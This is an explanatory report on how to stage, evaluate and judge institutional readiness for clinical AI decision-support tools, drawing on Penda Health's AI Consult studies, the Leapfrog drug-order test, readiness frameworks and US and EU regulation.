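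## How should the first live stages be run so that they inform the decision to expand?

An institution learns most from its first live stages if it decides beforehand what result would justify expansion, gives the tool to some clinicians and not others, and watches how they use it. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, did most of this with a language-model tool called AI Consult. It learned a lot about its software and staff, but two large studies have not settled whether the tool helps patients.

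### From fixed rules to a button

Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who study for three years, complete a year's internship, and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tools Penda built for them. The first, in 2019 and 2020, used fixed rules to remind clinicians how to treat some common conditions. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%, although Penda was also running other quality programmes. The rules covered too few conditions to help with most cases.

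In February 2024 Penda added a button that sent the patient's notes, without names, to a language model and returned advice. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases and scored the advice from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The advice scored 5 in 64 cases, 4 in 21 and 3 in 14, and one case had too little documentation to score. The team found no harmful advice but many cases in which clinicians had ignored good advice.

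A larger review of the same version was less reassuring. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians examined 1,469 uses from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%), including 37 with major safety concerns. Clinicians followed this advice at least partly in 67 cases, though follow-up found no resulting injuries.

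If the 7.8% rate is right, an audit of 99 cases would find no harmful advice only about once in 3,000 tries, so chance doesn't explain the difference. The reviewers probably applied a stricter standard. Many of the major concerns were judgment calls, and most involved advice that left out something important or endorsed a mistake already in the notes. But even if only the 37 major cases count as harmful, an audit of 99 cases would find no harmful advice about 8% of the time. An audit of about a hundred cases can therefore detect a tool that is often dangerous, but it can't establish that a tool is safe.

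The larger review also showed that the amount of use is a poor measure of how much the advice changes what clinicians do. In 62% of the cases, the clinician asked for advice and then changed nothing.

### Red, yellow and green

Penda redesigned the tool in January 2025 so that clinicians no longer had to ask for its feedback. The software now checks the notes whenever a clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means the model has no concerns. A yellow bell means moderate concerns, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up means serious concerns, and the clinician has to acknowledge it but can then continue without changing the entry.

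Penda's staff found several faults by testing the design themselves. They had first planned to run the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. In one version, acknowledging a red alert set off another check, which could produce another alert. The first design also had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

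### An induction month for half the clinicians

On January 30, 2025, Penda gave the new tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran with its output hidden, so Penda could see which alerts those clinicians would have received and what they did without them.

The first month was an induction period, with training at the start but no coaching. Penda's staff also sat with clinicians at every clinic and found that the advice often arrived too late to use. With so many clinicians working at once, requests to the model had piled up and slowed down. Engineers rewrote the code, and the average response time fell to under three seconds. A few testers could not have produced that load, and an audit of the advice would have missed the fault because the advice itself was sound. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health*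 (2025) mentions another fault from the same month, which was that the tool flagged missing blood pressure readings for children even though Penda does not routinely take them.

That month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool generated several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts were not reliably visible at that point and the software did not yet record acknowledgements. Before go-live, teams should confirm that alerts appear on the screen.

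A young adult in the group with hidden output also died. The patient had chest pain and a fast heartbeat, and the notes had set off several red alerts. Penda's reviewers thought both deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had seen and followed the alerts. Such cases make it hard to defend withholding a warning, but two deaths reviewed afterwards aren't enough to estimate how often the tool would save a life.

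### The "left in red" rate

To track whether clinicians were acting on the serious alerts, Penda used one measure, the share of visits in which the model's last check of at least one part of the notes was red. If a clinician prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic, gets a red alert and removes the drug, the software checks again and will probably show yellow or green. If the clinician instead acknowledges the alert and keeps the drug, the visit is left in red.

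At the start, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an alert still red, both when clinicians saw the alerts and when the alerts were hidden. Comparing the two groups showed that displaying the alerts was changing almost nothing. Counting acknowledged alerts would have made the tool look successful, because the software required clinicians to acknowledge every one.

Penda reviewed the red alerts, judged most of them good, and in March began coaching. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how they used the tool, and managers told clinicians their left-in-red rates and how they ranked against their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group. Clinicians with the tool also began to avoid triggering red alerts, and the share of their visits in which any part of the notes first came up red fell from 45% to 35%.

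They may have been learning medicine, or learning what to type to get a better rating from the model. Once managers rank people on a number, some will improve it by changing what they type. A clinician who correctly rejects bad advice also makes the number worse, because it is calculated as if every alert were right. Korom and colleagues compared the colours with physicians' ratings and found them informative for some decisions but not others. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits with treatment left in red and 34% of those left in green. For the choice of tests, the figures were 29% and 31%, so the colour did not indicate whether the tests were well chosen.

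### The 2025 results

The main comparison covered March 1 to April 18, when coaching was under way. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool read the notes from a random sample of visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the group with the tool (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). This amounts to one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

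Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, but the group sizes in their table, 20,589 and 18,990, add up to 39,579. OpenAI's web page lists the first group as 20,859, so two digits in the table are probably swapped. This doesn't affect the error rates, which come from 5,666 rated visits across the whole rollout.

OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and selected the 108 physicians who rated the visits. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI and ten for Penda. Random assignment and blinded ratings protect against much of the bias these ties could cause. The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29), but random disagreement is more likely to hide a real difference than to produce a false one.

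The cause of the improvement is harder to identify. During the induction month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a result compatible with no effect. Korom and colleagues credit the coaching for the larger effect later. That is plausible, but Penda also fixed the slow responses and the unreliable alerts around the same time, and the difference between the two periods could be partly chance. The 13% reduction therefore reflects the repaired tool and the coaching together. Penda could have separated their effects by coaching a random half of the clinicians who had the tool.

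The tool also seemed to lengthen visits. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with it and 13.0 without. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the tool group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. This difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered.

### A randomized trial with 9,691 patients

A second study, this one designed to measure patient outcomes, began four days after the rollout ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report the trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. It randomized 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

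The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes both a large benefit and a slight harm, so the trial did not establish whether the tool helps.

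The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. They accepted this advice far more often than clinicians accept most of the drug alerts discussed earlier, but the panel considered their response justified in only 28.4% of cases. At least 484 of the responses it criticized came from clinicians who had followed some of the advice, so the panel often judged partial acceptance inadequate.

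The trial may understate what the tool can do. Unlike the coaching period before it, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. If clinicians were assigned to new random groups regardless of their old ones, about half of those working without the tool had used it for the previous 11 weeks and may have kept some of what they learned. An institution planning two studies in a row should leave a gap between them or run the second with new clinicians.

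### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower. The likely reason is that some clinics had far more patients in one group than the other. At Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where most patients were in the tool group, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is.

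In this invented example, the tool reduces failures by a fifth at both clinics.

| Clinic | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 15 of 3,000 (0.5%) | 8 of 2,000 (0.4%) |
| High risk | 80 of 2,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Both | 95 of 5,000 (1.9%) | 104 of 5,000 (2.1%) |

The total makes the tool look harmful because the high-risk clinic contributes more of its patients. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the problem.

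This explanation is an inference, because Agweyu and colleagues do not report failure rates by clinic. Differences between individual clinicians could also contribute. The adjusted figure is still the better guide, since it comes from the main analysis and compares like with like. The estimated effect favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so this agreement is weaker support than it seems.

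A trial can avoid much of this problem by randomizing clinicians within each clinic, as Penda did in the earlier rollout. Readers then don't have to trust an adjustment that reverses the direction of the result.

### Better notes or better care?

In both Penda studies, process measures improved more clearly than outcome measures. In the trial, the odds that reviewers approved of the recorded diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds that they approved of the treatment plan were 71% higher. But it detected no improvement in specific practices such as correct antibiotic use or the treatment of high blood pressure, although some of these comparisons involved few patients.

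The tool may improve clinicians' notes more than their care. A reviewer who sees only the notes can't tell whether a clinician has started giving patients better instructions or has just started recording the instructions they already gave.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested advice from a language model at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each, then revised it after receiving the model's advice. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which. The researchers also offered patients with relevant symptoms tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia.

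After seeing the model's advice, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they said the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. Academic physicians who read the notes of 59 patients also saw an improvement. By their count, the share of plans with errors fell by 16 percentage points after revision. The doctors who had examined those 59 patients found a fall of only 4 points, which could have been chance. Across all the plans the examining doctors rated blind, the fall was 1 point.

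The model's advice did not significantly reduce missed cases or wrong treatments for malaria, urinary infection or anaemia. Health workers ordered fewer malaria laboratory tests that came back negative, but more that came back negative for urinary infection and anaemia. Of 27 extra anaemia tests, one was positive.

The health workers were also only slightly better than chance at choosing which of the model's suggestions to follow. About 53% of all its suggestions would have brought the plan closer to the doctor's, compared with 58% of those the health workers followed.

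The on-site doctors are not a perfect standard. Much of their disagreement with the academics concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and the academics, who had more training, may have judged the long-term danger better. The 59 patients were also unusual, selected mainly because the on-site doctors had seen serious problems or large changes in their plans. And the health workers wrote plans that nobody would carry out, using a different tool from Penda's and without coaching.

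Even so, the Nigerian study is a good reason to doubt that Penda's 13% and 16% reflect only better care. Penda could check by having a second clinician examine a random sample of patients. This would cost much more per visit than reading notes but need far fewer visits than a trial measuring treatment failure.

### When use grows and feedback shrinks

Popularity is an even weaker guide than notes to whether a tool should be expanded. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a chat assistant at a Brussels university hospital that finds and summarizes information in patients' records. It began with a one-month pilot among 28 senior doctors, 18 of whom used it daily. The hospital then opened it to all doctors, nurses and students. Over the next five months, 1,028 people used it, more than half of them at least weekly.

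After the expansion, the share of the assistant's responses that users rated fell from 5.8% to under 1%. The pilot doctors had volunteered and knew that someone was studying them, so they were probably keener to comment. They reported only one invented fact, but they had rated just 47 responses. Once the assistant was expanded, users sent more than 20,000 messages and left 190 ratings. If 3% of the responses had contained a serious error, about 600 responses would have been affected, and users rating at random would have flagged about six.

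*Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* describes a small American pilot in which feedback also declined, with the survey response rate falling from 71% to 49%. A pilot that relies on volunteers' comments may therefore get its best error reporting early, when it has the fewest users.

Griot and colleagues wanted to learn whether doctors would adopt the assistant, so they chose not to measure clinical outcomes or time saved. They answered that question well, but doctors can use a tool often and gain little from it. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, doctors chose the model's draft for 58% of their replies. Replies that made real use of a draft took 153 seconds, compared with 157 for those written from scratch.

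### Whom to randomize

Randomizing individual patients would give the most information per patient, but it works poorly for a tool like Penda's because a clinician who sees the advice for one patient will remember it for the next. Patients without the tool then benefit too, which shrinks the measured effect.

Randomizing clinicians avoids most of this, but colleagues can still talk to each other, and some patients see more than one clinician. In the Penda trial, 306 patients saw clinicians from both groups, and a configuration error briefly gave the tool to some clinicians who were supposed to work without it.

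Randomizing whole sites keeps the groups more separate, which matters for tools that change how a team works together. But a chain of 16 clinics then has only eight in each group. If one clinic has an epidemic or loses its best clinician, the comparison becomes less reliable.

An institution that expects to expand can instead introduce the tool everywhere in random order, as the SCREEN researchers did with their sepsis alert. With 16 clinics, four could start each month, so halfway through, eight would have the tool and eight would be waiting. Every clinic would eventually provide data from before and after it started using the tool, so lasting differences between clinics would matter much less. No clinic would have to go without the tool permanently.

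As in SCREEN, the analysis has to separate the tool's effect from other changes over time. The design also works badly if the developers keep changing the software, because the last clinics would receive a different product from the first. The design informs the decision to expand only if managers are willing to cancel the rollout to later clinics.

### How many patients a trial needs

The Penda trial's planners expected treatment to fail for 2% of patients without the tool and designed the trial to detect a fall to 1%. Few tools halve the failure rate, however. The adjusted result amounts to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, or a fall from 2.0% to roughly 1.5%. The approximate number of patients needed in each arm is

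n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, this is 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) ÷ 0.005², or about 10,800 patients per arm.

That figure treats every patient as independent. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so the 90th patient of one clinician adds less information than the first patient of another. To allow for this, researchers multiply the number by a design effect:

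Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ measures how alike the results of the same clinician's patients are. The trial's planners assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies that ρ is about 0.006.

| Change to detect | Patients per arm, if independent | Patients per arm, design effect 1.5 | Clinicians per arm, with 90 patients each |
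|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment errors fall from 57% to 50% | 800 | 1,200 | 13 |
| Treatment failures fall from 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 | 39 |
| Treatment failures fall from 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 | 180 |
| Treatment failures fall from 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,200 | 109,700 | 1,220 |

The top row of the table is close to what the 2025 study found. Errors in notes are common, so a pilot can detect a change in them with few patients, though clinicians' ratings of notes may vary more than the table assumes. Treatment failures are rare, so detecting a change in them takes many more patients, and detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many.

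Penda has only a little over 100 clinical officers, and following more patients per officer can't make up for that. With the same ρ, 50 clinicians per arm provide at most as much information as about 8,900 independent patients, however many they treat. On these assumptions, a trial of this design at Penda alone could not reliably detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%. Penda would need other clinic chains to join, or a design in which the same clinicians work both with and without the tool.

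In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, estimates that detecting a meaningful difference would require about 139,000 people. Enrolling that many at the trial's rate would take more than three years. The tool ran on GPT-4o, and much stronger models are already available, so the trial would end up evaluating a product that few clinics would still want.

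### What a pilot can settle

A pilot of Penda's size can show whether the software works under normal load, whether staff see and act on its output, and how much it costs. In Penda's trial, the model cost 4 cents per patient, and antibiotic spending was 15 cents per patient lower with the tool. A pilot can also detect large changes in common errors. It may rule out a disaster such as a doubling of treatment failures, which lies well outside the trial's confidence interval.

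A pilot can't rule out rare harm. Reviewers attributed none of the trial's serious adverse events to the tool, but with about 4,700 patients in the tool group, the true rate of such harm could still be as high as one in 1,600. At Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that rate would mean about 250 patients harmed annually. A pilot also can't detect a modest benefit to patients, and many useful tools are likely to offer no more than that.

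The decision to expand therefore has to allow for an unclear result on outcomes. For a cheap tool that clinicians can ignore and Penda can switch off, the evidence is enough to justify introducing it at more clinics in random order while continuing to count treatment failures. It would not justify the same step for an expensive tool, or for one that acted without a clinician's approval.

Managers should choose the measure that will decide expansion before they see the results, because the choice can determine whether the tool passes. If Penda had required better notes, the tool would have passed in April 2025, but it would have failed three months later if the requirement had been a statistically significant fall in treatment failures. It would have failed that test even if it was preventing one treatment failure in five.

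## How can one judge that an institution is ready for the next stage?

An accurate model can still fail in a hospital where nobody is free to answer its alerts. Judging readiness therefore requires assessing both the model and the institution that will use it. Researchers have good methods for assessing models, but mostly unvalidated checklists for assessing institutions. The main exception is a test in which US hospitals enter dangerous drug orders for fictional patients and count the warnings that appear.

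### Readiness of the model and readiness of the institution

*RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much one can learn from testing the model alone. It checks whether a model's output stays the same when staff record the same facts differently, whether the model works equally well for different groups of patients, and how many patients' results change when the threshold moves. The result of each check is pass, fail or inconclusive. On 99,492 records from US hospitals, a diabetes model easily passed the first check, but its AUC differed by 0.26 between groups of patients, and moving the threshold changed the result for up to 49% of patients.

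The inconclusive verdict is useful for small hospitals because a silent trial with six cases from a minority group can't show that a model works for that group. Recording a pass would hide the lack of evidence.

None of these checks shows whether a particular hospital can use the model. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) calls this question Institutional Alignment Readiness. Its authors work at the Philippine education department's AI research centre and designed the framework for public bodies with few resources. Each assessment covers one system at one scale of use, so a hospital could be ready to try a sepsis model on one ward without being ready to use it everywhere. The framework has five dimensions. The hospital examples in the last column are hypothetical.

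| Dimension | What the institution needs | A shortfall at a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional and operational compatibility | A route to approval, trained users, and a tool that fits their work | Most alerts arrive while nurses are changing shifts |
| Data ecosystem maturity | Access to enough representative data | Nurses' notes reach the database a day late |
| Human oversight capacity | Qualified people who can review, overrule and act on the output | No doctor covers the alerts at night |
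| Fiscal sustainability | Money for upkeep after the pilot | The grant that pays for monitoring ends in a year |
| Regulatory alignment readiness | Settled answers on privacy, consent and complaints | Lawyers have not cleared sending records to the vendor |

Legara and colleagues based the framework on two projects in a large national school system. One estimated young children's body measurements from photographs so that schools could refer those who might need help. The team collected data at one school and built an early model within two months. Adding more schools took more than six months longer because each needed approvals and coordination, and the school calendar limited when staff could collect data. The tool has since reached about a dozen schools. Wider use depends on more representative data, legal arrangements for sharing that data, and having somewhere to send the children the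 tool identifies.

The other project analysed recordings of children reading aloud to find early signs of learning difficulties. It replaced a project that had failed because the necessary data did not exist. Before the school system would expand it beyond a limited pilot, internal reviewers wanted limits on who could see the risk scores, a comparison with existing screening, rules against stigmatizing labels, and a plan for continuing the project when leaders changed.

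The framework sorts deficits by how they should affect deployment. Some, such as an unresolved question about whether sharing the data is legal, block it. Others limit its scope, so a school system that can train only a few operators might run a pilot but not expand. The rest need monitoring while deployment goes ahead.

This framework is more useful than an unranked checklist because it ties each problem to a decision. But Legara and colleagues set no cutoffs, and they acknowledge that two cases can't justify any. The cases are also weak evidence for the framework because it was derived from them. Both projects stalled, and neither shows what would have happened if the school system had gone ahead anyway. Unrepresentative data, one of the main problems in the photograph project, was as much a weakness of the model as of the institution.

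### Scores and committees

*High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a six-stage process for laboratories, with a readiness score out of 100. The score covers ten domains, including clinical need, performance, safety, monitoring and acceptance by pathologists. A high score in other domains can't offset an unmet critical requirement. If each domain carried ten points, for example, a laboratory with no monitoring plan could score 90 and still not pass. The total never authorizes a move to the next stage by itself.

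That rule makes sense because the conditions guard against different dangers. Excellent training, for example, doesn't help if nobody can switch off a faulty system. The total score is much less useful. Each laboratory can choose its own domains and weights, so a score of 80 at one laboratory may mean something different at another, and nobody has yet tested whether two assessors would give the same laboratory the same score.

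Duke Health in North Carolina relies on committees to oversee its clinical algorithms. In 2022, one committee and three subcommittees were overseeing 52 algorithms, according to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes four phases, including model development and a silent evaluation.

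Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), a draft form for a faster version of the process, lists what a team might submit before its tool goes live. The list includes results on current patients, a review of some patients' charts, training materials, a monitoring plan, and criteria for updating or retiring the tool. For a later review, Duke Health's *Sustained Impact Checkpoint* (2024) calls for a report on how the tool has performed, whether staff use it, and how it has affected care.

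The readiness form has no pass marks, so the committee has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI that keeps changing, contrasts this with fixed thresholds that sort each new version of a model into approval, conditional approval, clinical review or rejection. Thresholds are quicker to apply and harder to relax under pressure, but a committee can notice problems that nobody thought to measure, such as a ward that has just lost half its nurses. A hospital can use both by fixing a few minimum requirements in advance and leaving the rest to the committee.

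### A test with invented patients

The Leapfrog Group, a US nonprofit that large employers founded in 2000, tests whether hospitals' order entry systems warn about dangerous drug orders. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) describes the test. A hospital enters invented patients, with ages, diagnoses and laboratory results, into its live record system. A clinician then orders drugs for them and records every warning. Most of the orders come from real cases in which patients were injured or killed. The score is the share of dangerous orders that trigger a correct warning or a block.

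The test has protections against cheating. Hospitals have at most six hours to finish, and the orders include safe ones that should trigger no warning, so a hospital can't pass by reporting a warning every time. According to Leapfrog Group's *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025), a hospital that reports false warnings gets an "Incomplete Evaluation" and can't retake the test for 120 days. The test now also includes minor drug combinations that should not interrupt anyone, which discourages hospitals from switching on every alert to pass.

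Classen and colleagues analysed results from 2,314 hospitals.

| Dangerous orders | Average score, 2009 | Average score, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks, such as allergies and single doses | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks, such as laboratory results and age | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Allergies alone | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| Drugs unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis | 20.4% | 33.2% |

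The number of hospitals taking the test rose from 157 to 1,812 over this period, so the two columns describe largely different hospitals. Participation was also voluntary, and Classen and colleagues suspect that nonparticipants would have done worse.

Under the current standard in Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), a hospital must enter at least 85% of inpatient drug orders by computer, and its software must warn of at least 60% of the serious errors in a test. A hospital can therefore pass even if its software misses up to 40% of those errors. Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026) reports that 66% of hospitals met its standard in 2018 and 90% in 2025. Pass rates from different years may not be directly comparable, because an older version of the standard, described in an earlier Leapfrog report, required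 only 75% and 50%.

### The same product in different hospitals

The test also provides the best evidence that a good product doesn't make an institution ready. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* examines Medi-Span, a commercial database that supplies drug warnings to record systems. With every warning switched on, it scored 94%. The 358 hospitals that used it averaged between 61% and 69% from 2017 to 2019, and in 2018 individual scores ranged from 24% to 100%. The product could detect all of the potentially fatal orders, but hospitals caught an average of 81% of them that year.

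Differences between record-system vendors explained almost none of this variation. The variation probably came from each hospital's choices about which warnings to show and how to set them up. In 2024, scores at one health system's 16 hospitals ranged from 26% to 89%, although all used the same record system and drug database.

Two of the study's five authors work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells Medi-Span, and the finding that hospitals are responsible for the gap is in the company's interest. The 94% figure is also not a sensible target, because hospitals switch off some warnings to spare their staff from alert fatigue, which would probably be terrible with every warning on. But this doesn't explain why hospitals miss potentially fatal orders, since they have most reason to keep the warnings about those.

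This is a strong argument for testing each site after its own settings are in place, even when a sister hospital has already passed. The study recommends similar tests, at least once a year, for AI that helps with drug orders. A hospital could test a language model this way by writing patient notes with known errors and counting how many the model finds. It should keep the notes secret and change them regularly, or developers may adjust the model to pass.

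### Does a better score mean fewer injuries?

Classen and colleagues cite a 2013 study that compared test scores with actual harm in 1,000 admissions at five community hospitals. For every five-point increase in score, there were about four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions, a relative reduction of 43% (95% confidence interval 12% to 63%).

No other readiness measure here offers as much as this, but the effect is so large that it is hard to believe. If it held at every score, a hospital that improved from 50% to 70% would prevent 1 − 0.57⁴, or about 89%, of its preventable drug injuries. Hospitals with better warnings may also have better pharmacists and safer routines, and a comparison of five hospitals can't separate the effects of these. The study also found no clear link when it counted errors that could have caused injury together with those that did.

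The test also doesn't measure what clinicians do after a warning appears. The Alabama hospital whose prescribers overrode 98.9% of allergy alerts could get full marks for those alerts, so an institution also needs to measure how clinicians respond.

### Gates for each move between stages

The table below lists conditions for moving to the next stage, based on evidence from earlier stages. The last column shows whether there is evidence that ignoring a condition causes trouble, or whether the condition rests mainly on judgement.

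| Condition | Before a silent trial | Before limited live use | Before wider use | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local accuracy | The frozen model works on recent records it was not trained on | Sensitivity and positive predictive value meet the target on local patients, with outcomes checked | Each new site passes its own shorter check | Evidence |
| Alert load | An estimate from past data | Hidden alerts stay within an agreed daily limit | Live alerts stay within the limit, including repeats | Evidence that load matters; judgement on the limit |
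| Staff capacity | Someone has time to check outcomes | Enough staff for the busiest hours | The same at every new site, including at night | Judgement |
| Response to alerts | A draft plan for who will respond | Staff have practised the plan | Staff act on an agreed share of valid alerts | Evidence that it must be measured; judgement on the share |
| Incident reporting | A log of technical faults | Staff know how to report problems, and someone reads the reports daily | No serious reported fault remains open | Evidence from individual failures |
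| Tested rollback | The team can stop the software | Staff have practised working without it | The practice also works at the larger scale | Judgement |
| Named decision-maker | One person may stop the trial | One person approves the launch and can reverse it | The same person, with no duty to meet the launch date | Judgement |

Once a system is in wide use, there is no further expansion to approve, but the same conditions still apply as standing requirements.

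The evidence for local accuracy is the strongest. It includes the infant kidney model's failure in the clinic and the different thresholds that Epic's newer sepsis model needed at Michigan and Emory. The evidence on responses comes mainly from Penda, where displaying red alerts alone was not enough. The evidence on incident reporting comes from VA, where orders kept going missing long after a technician had reported the problem.

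Even in the rows marked as evidence, no study establishes the right number. For example, researchers have not compared injuries under a limit of two alerts per shift with injuries under a limit of five. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* recommends setting an "alert budget" before launch, such as a maximum number of alerts per clinician per shift, but each hospital has to choose its own. Writing the number down in advance still helps, because managers then can't choose a more convenient one after seeing the results.

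The rows marked as judgement may be as important as the others. For example, the need for a way to switch off a faulty system rests on judgement because nobody is likely to run a trial in which half the hospitals lack one. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a paper on AI in women's reproductive health, calls for written rollback procedures and for suspending a system when the data it needs are unavailable. A hospital can test its procedure by switching the tool off for an hour on a quiet afternoon and checking that staff notice and know what to do.

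For the last row, Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, recommend that each tool have one owner who understands the clinical work and another who understands the software. They also recommend that a separate team oversee the launch, with as little overlap between the two groups as possible. Economou directs Duke's oversight programme, so this advice comes partly from Duke itself, but the reason for it, that people who have spent a year preparing a launch are poorly placed to cancel it, applies anywhere.

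### How many people does it take to answer the alerts?

Staff capacity is the easiest condition to calculate. If a model produces 400 alerts a day across a hospital and each takes three minutes to check, checking them all takes 20 hours of staff time a day.

400 × 3 minutes = 1,200 minutes = 20 staff-hours a day

If the model has a positive predictive value of 14%, as in the first sepsis example, 56 of the 400 alerts are real. The hospital spends about 21 minutes of staff time for each real alert.

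One person on duty around the clock provides 24 hours, which seems to be enough. But alerts don't arrive at even intervals, so some have to wait. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly three minutes, the average wait is

wait = t × u ÷ [2 × (1 − u)]

where t is the time per alert and u is the share of the day that the person is busy. Here u is 20/24, or 83%, and the average wait is 7.5 minutes. If the number of alerts rises by 15% to 460, u becomes 96% and the average wait rises to about 35 minutes. A small change in patients or in the threshold can therefore overwhelm a team that was coping the week before.

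Alerts also cluster, because laboratories often release many results at about the same time. If 100 of the 400 alerts arrive between 7 and 9 in the morning, three people are needed to do five hours of work in those two hours. Keeping one person on duty 24 hours a day, seven days a week, takes at least four full-time employees, or about five with holidays and sick leave.

A hospital without enough staff to respond to every alert can raise the alert threshold and accept more missed cases, run the tool only on the wards with the sickest patients, or find a model with fewer false alarms. In Legara and colleagues' terms, the shortage limits the scope of deployment but doesn't have to block it. If the hospital goes ahead without changing anything, its staff will decide for themselves which alerts to skip.

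### What do regulators and accreditors require?

In the United States, no single body regulates all of these tools. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support from that definition if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. Yousef and colleagues point out that a vendor can't avoid regulation just by calling a product "decision support", because regulation also depends on the product's purpose and output. According to Joyce and colleagues, many tools for administration and note-taking fall outside the FDA's authority, and some fall outside federal regulation altogether.

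A separate federal transparency rule from 2024, HTI-1, requires that clinicians be able to see a tool's inputs, logic and performance in different groups of patients, according to Bellibatlu and colleagues. The rule works through the certification of record systems, so its duties fall more on vendors than on hospitals. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing the requirements for information about AI models, as part of a larger cut to its certification rules. Hospitals would then have to ask vendors for that information themselves, and small hospitals have little power to insist.

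In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and research group, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. Joyce and colleagues note that the guidance counts unsafe recommendations, falling performance and near misses as patient safety events, which gives hospitals a reason to record them before anyone is hurt.

Hospitals have one federal duty to assess themselves. Since 2022, CMS has required them to declare each year that they have reviewed a set of safety guides for electronic records, which includes the Leapfrog test. But a hospital that reviews the guides meets this requirement even if its systems are unsafe.

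The European Union is stricter. Software that counts as a medical device needs a CE mark, which shows that it meets EU requirements, before it goes on sale. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include much of the AI used to inform clinical decisions. Vendors must have their systems assessed, explain them to users and design them for human oversight. Hospitals must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system and keep its logs. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest.

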